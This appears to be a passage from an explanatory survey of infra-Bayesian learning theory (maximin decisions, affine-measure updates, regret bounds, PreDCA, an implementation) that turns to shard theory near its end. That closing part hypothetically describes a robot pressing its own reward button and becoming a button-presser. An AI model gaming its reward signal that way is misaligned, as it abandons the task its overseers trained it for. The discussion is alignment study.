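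## How does infra-Bayesianism let an agent reason about a world it cannot model?

The DeepMind theorems imply that a capable agent must know a lot about its world. But it cannot know everything, because it is part of that world and would have to model itself too. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how such an agent can still learn and plan with guarantees.

Most learning theory starts from a Bayesian agent. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything that might happen, and a prior, which gives a probability for each hypothesis. When evidence arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. If the true environment has a prior probability above zero, a condition called realizability, the agent's predictions will eventually match what it observes, as long as it keeps to the same policy.

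### Growing confident in a wrong hypothesis

Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes what can happen when the condition fails. An agent watches a sequence of coin tosses. Like Alice with her bent coin, it assumes a fixed bias and starts with every value equally likely, so it forecasts heads with the same formula, (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. If heads and tails alternate, its forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern even though no fixed bias could do better.

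Now suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 2,047 tosses the agent has seen 1,365 heads, including the last 1,024 tosses. It puts the chance of another head at two thirds, and is about 95 per cent sure that the coin's bias is within 0.02 of that figure. The next 2,048 tosses are all tails, and the agent still expects heads for the first 683 of them. By the end of the run it is equally sure that the bias is within 0.015 of one third, but the next 4,096 tosses are all heads. The agent grows more certain of its estimate with each run, even though its model of the coin is still wrong.

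An engineer who knew about the doubling runs could add them to the agent's hypotheses, but nobody can give the agent a hypothesis that describes the whole world. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent, and a world that contains the agent is not simpler. Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. They give this false claim a probability of one because all their hypotheses are simple. She also compared the problem to a paradox of self-reference, in which someone who hears a prediction of what they will do can do the opposite.

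One of Gelb's readers objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose a machine takes in a network of points and reports either the size of the largest group whose members are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute for big networks, but the learner can tell which one the machine reports by feeding in 100 points that are all linked to each other. The answer will be 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable collection of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right for any agent that acts in the open world.

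### Sets of distributions

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Kosoy and Appel represent it by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution.

For example, an agent watching an endless sequence of bits might suspect that every second bit is zero and know nothing about the others. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make every second bit zero with certainty. The other bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce. Averaging over the set, as a Bayesian could, gives a single distribution with definite and possibly terrible predictions about the other bits.

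The agent scores each policy π by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution μ in the set C,

V(π) = min over μ in C of E[reward | μ, π],

and follows the policy with the highest score. This is the maximin rule. If the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least V(π). The theory requires the set to be closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every average of its members. This costs nothing, since an average of two distributions cannot score lower than both of them. Such a set is called a credal set.

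Gelb illustrates the rule with a betting game against Omega, an extremely good predictor. Omega asks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. The player can decline to bet, or bet on the answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian player always finds a bet attractive, because one of the two answers to any question must have a probability of at least one half. But the player would answer both questions correctly only one time in four. The rest of the time, Omega can foresee a wrong answer and ask that question, so the player loses an average of 47.5 cents (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). To avoid this, the Bayesian would have to believe that betting somehow influences the facts.

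An infra-Bayesian player's set includes every way Omega might choose the question. For any bet, one of these ways leads to an expected loss, so every bet has a negative score. Declining scores zero, which is higher, so the player declines.

### A choice between two arms

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slot machine with two arms, where each pull pays either 1 or nothing. The first arm's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances may change every round, for reasons the agent cannot discover.

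In the worst case, the first arm pays out with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per round. If the probabilities are actually 0.7 and 0.4, it earns 0.3 less per round than it would from the first arm. But an agent that always pulled the first arm could earn as much as 0.5 less per round than it would from the second, if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8.

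A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior before it can act. If it is certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, it will pull the first arm. If it considers all values in the two ranges equally likely, it expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. The example therefore doesn't show that Bayesians choose badly. The maximin rule's advantage here is that it needs only the two ranges.

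The infra-Bayesian agent will stay with the second arm even if it sees the first pay out more often for a thousand rounds, because its hypothesis allows the chances to change in the next round. If it instead believed that the chances were unknown but fixed, it could try both arms and favor the one that has paid out more often, which works well in the long run whatever the chances are. Knightian uncertainty prevents learning only when past outcomes put no limits on future ones.

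### Why the agent must remember what it has ruled out

An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance needs only sets of probability distributions and the maximin rule. If it revises its beliefs along the way, it also needs an update rule. The obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, can make the agent abandon its own plan.

Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, and Kosoy explain the problem with a coin game in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). A player sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The rewards depend on which of two machines is running the game, and the player has no probabilities for that. One reader suggested changing a single reward from 0 to 0.1, which makes the problem easier to see:

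| Machine | Coin tails, player says "tails" | Coin tails, player says "heads" | Coin heads, player says "tails" | Coin heads, player says "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is never worse, so only the response to heads is in doubt. Before the toss, the player compares two plans:

- Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 with Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 with Reverse. The worst case is 0.5.
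- Matching the coin is worth 1 with Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 with Reverse. The worst case is 0.3.

The player decides to always say "tails", and the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half under both machines, so Bayes' rule leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" now earns 1 or 0.1, while saying "tails" earns 0 or 1, so "heads" has the better worst case, 0.1 rather than 0. The player switches to "heads", which is the plan worth only 0.3.

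Before the toss, the player could accept a possible zero from Copy because Copy would have given a high reward if the coin had landed tails. After seeing heads, the player forgot this. To fix the problem, the player records what each machine would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Reverse. With these amounts added, "tails" is worth 0.5 with Copy and 0.75 with Reverse, and "heads" is worth 1 and 0.3. These are the same values as before the toss, so the player keeps to the plan.

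The reader who suggested the 0.1 could not see why the player should defer to a plan made before the toss. The authors replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. Learning guarantees describe how well a policy does as judged from the prior, so an agent that stops judging policies that way may lose them.

### Affine measures and the update rule

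The recorded amount is part of a mathematical object called an affine measure, written (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale and b is the offset, and neither number can be negative. If f gives the reward for each history, on a scale from 0 to 1, the affine measure values it at λE_μ[f] + b. A set Ψ of affine measures values it at the lowest of these figures:

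E_Ψ[f] = min over (λμ, b) in Ψ of (λE_μ[f] + b).

Suppose the agent makes an observation. Let L be 1 for histories that fit it and 0 for all others, and let g be the reward that the agent's plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The first part deletes the excluded histories without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The second part moves the value of the excluded histories into the offset. Finally, the agent subtracts E_Ψ[0] from every offset, then divides every scale and offset by E_Ψ[1] − E_Ψ[0], so that a reward of 0 in every history is again worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every history is again worth 1.

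In the coin game, both affine measures begin with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, each has half its probability left, and the offsets are 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse. The last step subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which leaves offsets of 0.5 and 0. Saying "tails" now scores 0.5 and saying "heads" scores 0.1, so "tails" still ranks higher.

The lost probability also reflects how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50 per cent and another gave it 1 per cent, they keep 0.5 and 0.01 of their original weight. Without an offset, this would give the second distribution too much influence, because it could now contribute at most 0.01 and would nearly always be the worst case. The offset adds back what the agent expected from the other 99 per cent.

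Bayes' rule is the special case in which the set contains one ordinary distribution μ. After the update, the offset is some constant c, and the value of f is

(E_μ[Lf] + c − c) / (P(L) + c − c) = E_μ[Lf] / P(L),

which is the usual expected value of f given the observation. The offset cancels because it adds the same amount to every option. In a larger set the offsets can differ, so they can change which option has the best worst case.

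Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot fully separate its beliefs from its goals. Because g appears in the update, what the agent believes after an observation depends on what it wants and on what it would have done had it observed something else.

### What is an infradistribution?

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures that assigns a value of 0 to a constant reward of 0 and a value of 1 to a constant reward of 1. It must also contain every point that could be added without lowering the value of any reward. Some of these extra points involve negative probabilities, balanced by a large enough offset, but they never affect a decision. Adding them ensures that any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one reward.

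Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that starts from expected values. An ordinary probability distribution is a linear rule for computing expected values, so the value of two rewards together is the sum of their separate values. An infradistribution relaxes linearity to concavity, so a mixture of two rewards can be worth more than the average of their values, but never less. It must also never give a larger reward a smaller value.

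Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents in the worst case, and so is a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Together they are worth $1, because one of them must pay. An agent that values tickets this way would refuse to buy either ticket alone for 50 cents but would buy the pair for 90 cents.

### What was new?

Philosophers and statisticians had worked with sets of probabilities for decades, calling the subject imprecise probability, and engineers who design robust controllers also plan for the worst model in a set. Kosoy had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began, and she and Appel derived much of the earlier mathematics themselves before discovering that it existed. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal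 sets, which generalise probability distributions.

They mainly added the offset, which makes a consistent update rule possible, and a connection to reinforcement learning theory. Aryal and colleagues point out that robust controllers are usually built for environments that do not depend on the agent's policy. Infra-Bayesianism can also handle many environments that do, such as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a being predicts your choice.

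### The learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, whose aims include proving how an AI system will behave over time in an environment it does not know in advance. Kosoy wants alignment to be provable in some mathematical model, but a proof that assumed realizability would not cover an AI that acts in the real world.

The same obstacle appears elsewhere in alignment. A self-improving AI needs a model of itself, but that model cannot be perfect. Two agents cannot have perfect models of each other either, because each agent's model of the other would have to include the other's model of it. In all these cases, Kosoy would have the agent describe the parts of its world that it can and leave the rest open. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's series of tutorials, shows how an agent can do this by grouping many detailed states of the world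 into a few coarse ones and allowing a set of possible transitions between them. The agent can then ignore the details and still have a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world.

Kosoy also sees a link with logic. When hypotheses are represented as sets, the overlap of two sets is the hypothesis that both are true, and the smallest convex set containing them acts as "or". She hopes this will provide a language for building complicated hypotheses from simple ones, and that some problems in this language will be easier to compute than their counterparts in ordinary logic.

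A guarantee about reward makes an AI safe only if the reward reflects what people want, and infradistributions do not ensure that it does. They would let other parts of the agenda address this problem without assuming that the AI understands the whole world.

### Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent scores a policy by its worst case within each set, then averages these scores using the prior. One reader of the 2020 posts remarked that a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds but doesn't choose policies by how well they would turn out in that case. The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either, since it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis.

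Suppose an agent can either work or phone its family. Working is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 0 if a meteor is about to strike, while phoning is worth 0.2 and 0.1. If a single set contains both possibilities, working scores 0 in the worst case and phoning scores 0.1, so the agent phones every day. If the agent instead gives the ordinary day a probability of 95 per cent and the meteor 5 per cent, working scores 0.95 and phoning 0.195, so it works. If both actions were worth 0 when the meteor struck, the meteor would not affect the choice between them.

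Another reader imagined an agent burning fuel just to keep a hostile superintelligence from ever using it. By the same reasoning, the agent would do this only if the benefit in the hostile world, multiplied by that world's probability, exceeded the loss in the normal world, multiplied by the normal world's probability.

This reply answers the objection if the prior is sensible, but the agent's designer must still decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and the meteor example shows how much can depend on that choice. The reader who raised the stroke also observed that the true worst case may lie outside every set the agent considers. The guarantee therefore still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the world fits at least one of the sets. Kosoy defends this requirement by arguing that it is far more plausible for the world to have some simple properties an agent can exploit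 than for the whole world to be simple.

Another criticism is that sensible caution comes in degrees. Suppose someone else chooses every second bit in a sequence and seems to favour ones slightly. A cautious person might bet a little on a one, but an agent whose only hypothesis places no constraint on those bits would never bet. The authors' answer is to add narrower hypotheses to the prior, under which the bits are partly predictable. The agent would then probably place occasional bets and stop if it kept losing.

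The critic also wondered whether planning for the best case would work equally well. It would not give the agent a minimum it can count on, which is the reason for planning for the worst case. Securing that minimum can mean giving up reward, however. When Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that did not assign a probability to a hidden trap, it lost far more reward in mostly safe worlds than Bayesian agents that knew how rare the traps were.

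## What has infra-Bayesianism proved and built?

An agent that plans for the worst case can guarantee itself some minimum reward if it knows which of its hypotheses is true. Usually it doesn't know, so it has to learn the best available guarantee from experience. Most of the theory's proven results are about how quickly an agent can do this.

The multi-armed bandit generalizes the slot-machine problem to any number of options, called arms. In the textbook version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, instead gives each arm a credal set.

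### Learning what can be guaranteed

The thesis describes a game between a learner and an adversary. The true hypothesis h comes from a class that the learner knows, but the learner does not know which member it is. In each round the learner picks an arm x, and the adversary picks any distribution in the set h(x). The learner then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward r(x, y). The best reward per round that anyone who knew h could guarantee is

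V = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and the learner's regret after N rounds is

N × V − E[total reward].

The learner is therefore compared with a player who knows the true hypothesis but cannot foresee the adversary's choices. This is a weaker standard than comparing it with the best policy for the actual world.

Kosoy's example is a city with three roads. Two run from a suburb, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and the third crosses both. The learner sets the traffic lights each day and wants to keep total waiting time low. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, and so is the average traffic on the third road. The learner assigns no probabilities to how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, because the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves.

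A light that is red for 60 seconds and green for 30 stops two drivers in three for an average of 30 seconds, so the average wait across all drivers is 20 seconds. If red and green each last 30 seconds, the average wait is 7.5 seconds. If the beach road had the first light and the cinema road the second, the worst case would be everyone going to the beach. A planner who knew the two traffic totals would therefore give both crossings the same timings. The learner has to discover the totals, because they determine how much green time the third road should get.

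Kosoy proved that an algorithm called IUCB has regret of at most

Õ(R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of equations each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, and C is the range of the reward. R limits how far an error in the observed outcomes can throw off the learner's estimate of the hypothesis. S is the sine of an angle, and it is small when the set of allowed averages only grazes the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

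The most important factor is √N. If the learner plays four times as long, its total regret doubles, so its average regret per round halves. Ordinary linear bandits, a special case, have the same rate, and no algorithm can improve on it in general.

IUCB assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, but acts as if the most favorable remaining hypothesis is true. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the average reward is at least as high as the guarantee, there is no regret. If it is lower, the outcomes are evidence against the hypothesis, and the algorithm can narrow the set of hypotheses it considers.

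The theorem needs strong assumptions. A hypothesis can be that leisure trips average exactly 600 a day, but not that they average at least 600. Kosoy shows that allowing inequalities can make learning much slower. In one family of problems with D-dimensional outcomes, regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.8 when D is 11. Excluding inequalities is a serious restriction because partial knowledge is often a range or a minimum. The restriction matters less with only a few arms, since older algorithms for adversarial bandits already cover that case.

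### A general theory of what can be learned

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) dropped the linear equations and allowed any class of hypotheses that assign a convex set of distributions to each action. An action can be a complete policy for an episode with many steps, so the framework includes a form of reinforcement learning. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but the people around it react to its past actions in ways that are hard to predict.

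The paper extends a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which starts from the idea that a good action should either earn a high reward or teach the agent something. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret an agent may have to accept from hypotheses that its actions can barely distinguish from its current beliefs, where ε sets how close counts as "barely". The main theorem is that over T rounds

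regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how much those predictions overestimate the agent's reward, and δ is the probability that a limit fails. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β stays roughly constant, the first term grows like √T.

The predictions come from a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast conflicts with it. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can win forever, and the forecast therefore cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis. For 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1 per cent, β is ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.2, however long the game lasts.

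An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast reward is too high. This bettor is needed because a true hypothesis may set only a lower bound on an arm's reward, such as 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic.

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound, but it doesn't match the upper bound. If dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^0.75 and the lower like T^0.5, ignoring the contribution from prediction. The two bounds still determine which problems allow regret to grow more slowly than T^c for some fixed c below 1, as long as a good enough predictor exists.

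For linear bandits, the new theory reduced the factor D_Z² to D_Z. For episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, it gave a regret bound of Õ(H√(S³AT)) over T episodes, where the best earlier result, by Yi Tian and colleagues, grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before the other factors. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, so this part of infra-Bayesianism has passed peer review. But Appel and Kosoy did not address how long the calculations would take.

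### Fast algorithms and where they stop

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) addressed that question in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* ("robust" is the newer name for "imprecise"). They found an algorithm with Õ(√T) regret whose running time is polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds, T. It works when the arms fill a ball, the possible outcomes fill another ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations.

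Their first version played each arm for a block of n rounds before reconsidering. Its regret was about n + T/√n, which reaches its minimum of about T^(2/3) when n is also about T^(2/3). The final version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly conflict with what the learner believed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, using notes that the two authors had built up over several months.

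Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning a fast general method for it would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. This is unwelcome because finite lists of outcomes are common. In another example from the 2024 thesis, a doctor adjusts doses for a patient who may or may not have each of three symptoms, which gives eight possible outcomes.

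In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where this is easy but learning is still hard. Efficient learning will therefore need more special structure than the general theory assumes.

### Does low regret mean sensible behaviour?

Before the thesis appeared, a SERI MATS scholar examined how far the theory guarantees good behaviour in worlds the agent cannot fully describe. The scholar judged the guarantees fairly weak but better than those of classical learning theory.

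Suppose an agent loses 1 point whenever it presses a button and 10 points whenever the next bit in a sequence is a one. The button has no effect on the bits. The agent's foolish policy is to press the button as long as the bits alternate between zero and one, and to stop for good when the pattern breaks.

A classical agent whose hypotheses all give the bits a fixed bias can follow this policy and still have low regret. If the bits are fair coin flips, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent presses the button only twice on average. But if the bits always alternate, it presses the button forever.

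An infra-Bayesian agent can have the same flaw if each of its hypotheses only limits the chance of a one to some range. If an adversary can make the bits alternate, the agent could lose 6 points a round, 5 from the ones and 1 from the button. But the same adversary could make the agent lose 10 points a round by producing only ones. The alternating sequence is therefore never the worst case, so a low worst-case regret doesn't rule out the foolish policy.

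The advantage of infra-Bayesianism appears once the agent has the hypothesis "every second bit is zero", which leaves the other bits unspecified. The adversary can now take only 5 points a round from the bits, so it gains by making them alternate and taking a sixth point from the button. The foolish policy now has a regret of 1 point a round, so the guarantee rules that policy out.

The hypothesis doesn't need to capture the whole pattern. Suppose the ones occur at square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free, while the simple hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is zero allows ones at 67 per cent. An adversary that keeps to the square-free pattern gives up about 0.6 points a round and gains 1 from the button, so a policy of pressing the button on this sequence would again have high regret.

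The scholar's main doubt was whether an agent could have enough such hypotheses. For example, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand might then have a run of good luck that none of its hypotheses explains. A worst-case adversary would never have allowed the luck, so the guarantee no longer covers what the agent does next, and the agent might touch the stove.

The reply was that sensible algorithms touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommends it, and that some such exploration may be unavoidable with a rich enough set of hypotheses. The scholar answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that good weather was an odd reason to lose a guarantee about it. I think the objection holds. The reply suggests that certain algorithms are unlikely to touch the stove, but the theory was supposed to provide a guarantee. Attempts in the same discussion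 to formulate a stronger guarantee ran into difficulties. The later regret bounds show how fast an agent can learn but do not address this problem.

Traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences, are also an unsolved problem in both classical and infra-Bayesian learning theory. If one of two doors leads to permanent misery and the agent doesn't know which, no policy has low regret under both hypotheses. The problem doesn't arise in the theorems on bandits and episodes because every round or episode offers the same choices again.

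### Which computations is the universe running?

In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to cover an agent's place in the physical world and called the extension infra-Bayesian physicalism. A physicalist agent has joint hypotheses about the state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs, not only hypotheses about its own inputs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from these hypotheses which computations the universe is running.

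Roughly, a computation is running if a different output would have meant a different universe. Suppose a screen shows a 7. The universe is running a calculation if the agent's hypothesis is that the screen shows the calculation's thousandth digit, whatever that digit is, but not if the hypothesis is that someone painted a 7 on the screen. The agent can work out where it is in the universe by asking where its own program is running and on what inputs. Its goals can be about computations, such as a person's thoughts, as well as what it observes.

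The mathematics restricts those goals so that a physicalist agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. The agent therefore cannot regard a mind in agony as worse than no mind, which many people would consider a serious defect in a theory meant to represent human values.

Kosoy built an alignment proposal called PreDCA on this foundation. The letters stand for precursor detection, classification and assistance:

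- The AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from running.
- It works out which of them is its user.
- It infers the user's goals from the user's behaviour and helps to achieve them.

The AI recognises agents and infers their goals by estimating how likely a random policy would be to achieve a goal as well as the agent does. If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well as the user's actual policy, that is 10 bits of evidence that the user is skilled at pursuing the goal. The AI favours simple goals that the user appears skilled at pursuing.

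Each step has a difficulty. The programmer's colleagues, and arguably evolution, could also have prevented the AI from running, so the classification needs a reliable way to exclude them. The AI might believe that it is in a simulation and treat the simulators as its users. People often act against their own goals, and may not have a single goal that a formula could recover. PreDCA is best read as a precise statement of what an alignment solution might compute, since it includes no practical way to compute it.

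### The first working agent

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues wrote the first program to run infra-Bayesian updates. They did so in SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Their agent stores only the corners of its infradistribution, because the worst case can always be computed from the corners alone. The update rule creates no new corners, so the list does not grow. When they gave the agent a single affine measure, its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

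They then tested it on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability a, the average rewards are:

- 10a for taking only the opaque box;
- 10(1 − a) + 1, or 11 − 10a, for taking both.

Taking one box and taking two have the same average payoff when 20a = 11, where a is the predictor's accuracy, so a = 0.55. Above that accuracy the agent should take one box, and in the experiment it did. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, one box is worth $9 on average and two are worth $2.

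The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning did not affect its choice either, because each policy led to a single known distribution. The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and its model included the predictor's response to them. A Bayesian agent that did the same would make the same choice.

The trap experiment tested worst-case reasoning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a prior probability for it. The table shows the agents that always chose the arm they valued most.

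| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no safer than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so this regret equals 99 pulls of the worse arm. If runs lasted 100 pulls, as the figures imply, the agent almost never used the better arm.

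These figures also imply that the trap went off about once in 100 pulls. The average loss in a risky world was therefore 10 per pull, compared with the better arm's advantage of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that had learned which arm was better would still avoid that arm if it put the probability of a risky world above 4 per cent. The agent that failed started with a probability of 1 per cent, so even a moderately cautious Bayesian agent would have avoided most of the damage. The experiment does show how the infra-Bayesian agent protects a designer who cannot justify any particular probability, and how much reward is given up for that protection.

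Aryal and colleagues acknowledge their program's limits. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so nothing the agent does changes the situation it faces next. Its regret also grows linearly, so its average regret per round does not shrink with experience. This is consistent with the √N theorems because they measure regret against the best guarantee, while the trap experiment measures it against a player who knows everything about the world.

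### New people and new money

Researchers at universities now work on the theory. Kosoy has moved to the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa, and she and Vinayak Pathak also belong to CORAL, a small organisation that does this kind of research. Brittany Gelb, who wrote *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, has made the theory easier for newcomers to learn. The implementation had 15 authors, not including Kosoy, and 14 of them were from different universities.

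Funding has changed too. MIRI, a university scholarship and the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity in the effective altruism movement, supported the 2024 thesis. ARIA was among the funders of the 2025 paper. By October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak were thanking ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for funding. The organisation Kairos paid for the SPAR project. Even so, Kosoy is an author of all three papers on regret, and the main theorems still depend on a very small group.

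## Where do an agent's values come from, according to shard theory?

In *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve forum posts, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how rewards produce an agent's values. They started with people, the only examples of general intelligence available. Pope and Turner thought that people and other things that actually learn from reward are poorly described as starting with a reward function and trying to get as much reward as they can, as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

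### How a child comes to value a friend

Mia is three and has just met Sam at nursery. She pulls a face, he smiles, and an inborn circuit in her brain responds to the smile with a burst of reward. This crude circuit reacts to smiling faces and contains no information about Sam, because Mia's genes could not have encoded whom she would meet.

The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, a process called credit assignment. Mia had noticed Sam and thought of pulling a face, so she becomes more likely to do both in similar situations. In the adult version that CHAI describes, the strengthened thoughts include deciding to meet a friend and telling a joke.

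Meanwhile, Mia's brain is learning to predict what she will see and hear next. This gives her a concept of Sam as someone who still exists when he is out of sight. Later rewards can strengthen thoughts that use the concept, such as "Sam will be at the park". After many such episodes she has a shard, a learned influence that activates when she sees Sam or is reminded of him and makes her more likely to choose plans involving him. She now values Sam, as she understands him, more than smiles or reward.

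On Saturday, Mia could visit Sam or bake biscuits with her grandmother, and she has shards that push her towards each plan. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, where a bid is a push on Mia's planning that earlier rewards have strengthened. For example, the shard for Sam might bring back a memory of her last visit, if such memories have led to visits before. If she thinks of inviting Sam to bake with them, both shards push her towards that plan, and she will probably choose it. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards have no world model of their own and are optimisers only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium is.

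By the age of 15, Mia can predict how her feelings will change. Suppose a new group of friends despises Sam, and she can tell that after a year with them she would stop caring about him. That future looks bad by her current values, so she has a reason to avoid the group. On AXRP, Pope said that a programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but not one that stopped her being a good person. He added that other people's approval helps determine which of our inclinations we come to defend like this.

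### Reward is not the optimization target

In July 2022, Turner argued that reward changes an agent but does not necessarily make the agent want reward. He had previously believed, despite writing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, what textbooks often teach, which is that reinforcement learning produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward.

He was mainly discussing policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a network according to the rewards that follow its actions. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each weight w changes by the rule

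w → w + α × R × ∂(log p)/∂w,

where p is the probability the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the steps. The derivative gives the direction that makes the action more probable, and a positive R determines only how far the weight moves in that direction.

Suppose a robot sees a piece of litter and either picks it up or rolls past, with probabilities proportional to eˣ and eʸ. The weights x and y both start at zero, so each choice has a 50 per cent chance. If α = 1, a reward of 1 for picking up the litter raises the chance of doing it again to 73 per cent, and a reward of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The rule works whether or not the robot knows the reward exists.

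Now suppose a person presses a reward button whenever the robot puts litter in a bin. The robot's computations just before each reward are about litter and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot discovers that it could press the button itself. Doing so would gradually turn it into a button-presser, and the litter would pile up. If the robot can foresee this, it has the same reason to leave the button alone as Mia has to avoid the new group.

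Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward does not favour reward-seekers in particular, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people care mainly about that. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if it explores every possibility, which for a person would include trying cocaine.

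### Where the argument stops

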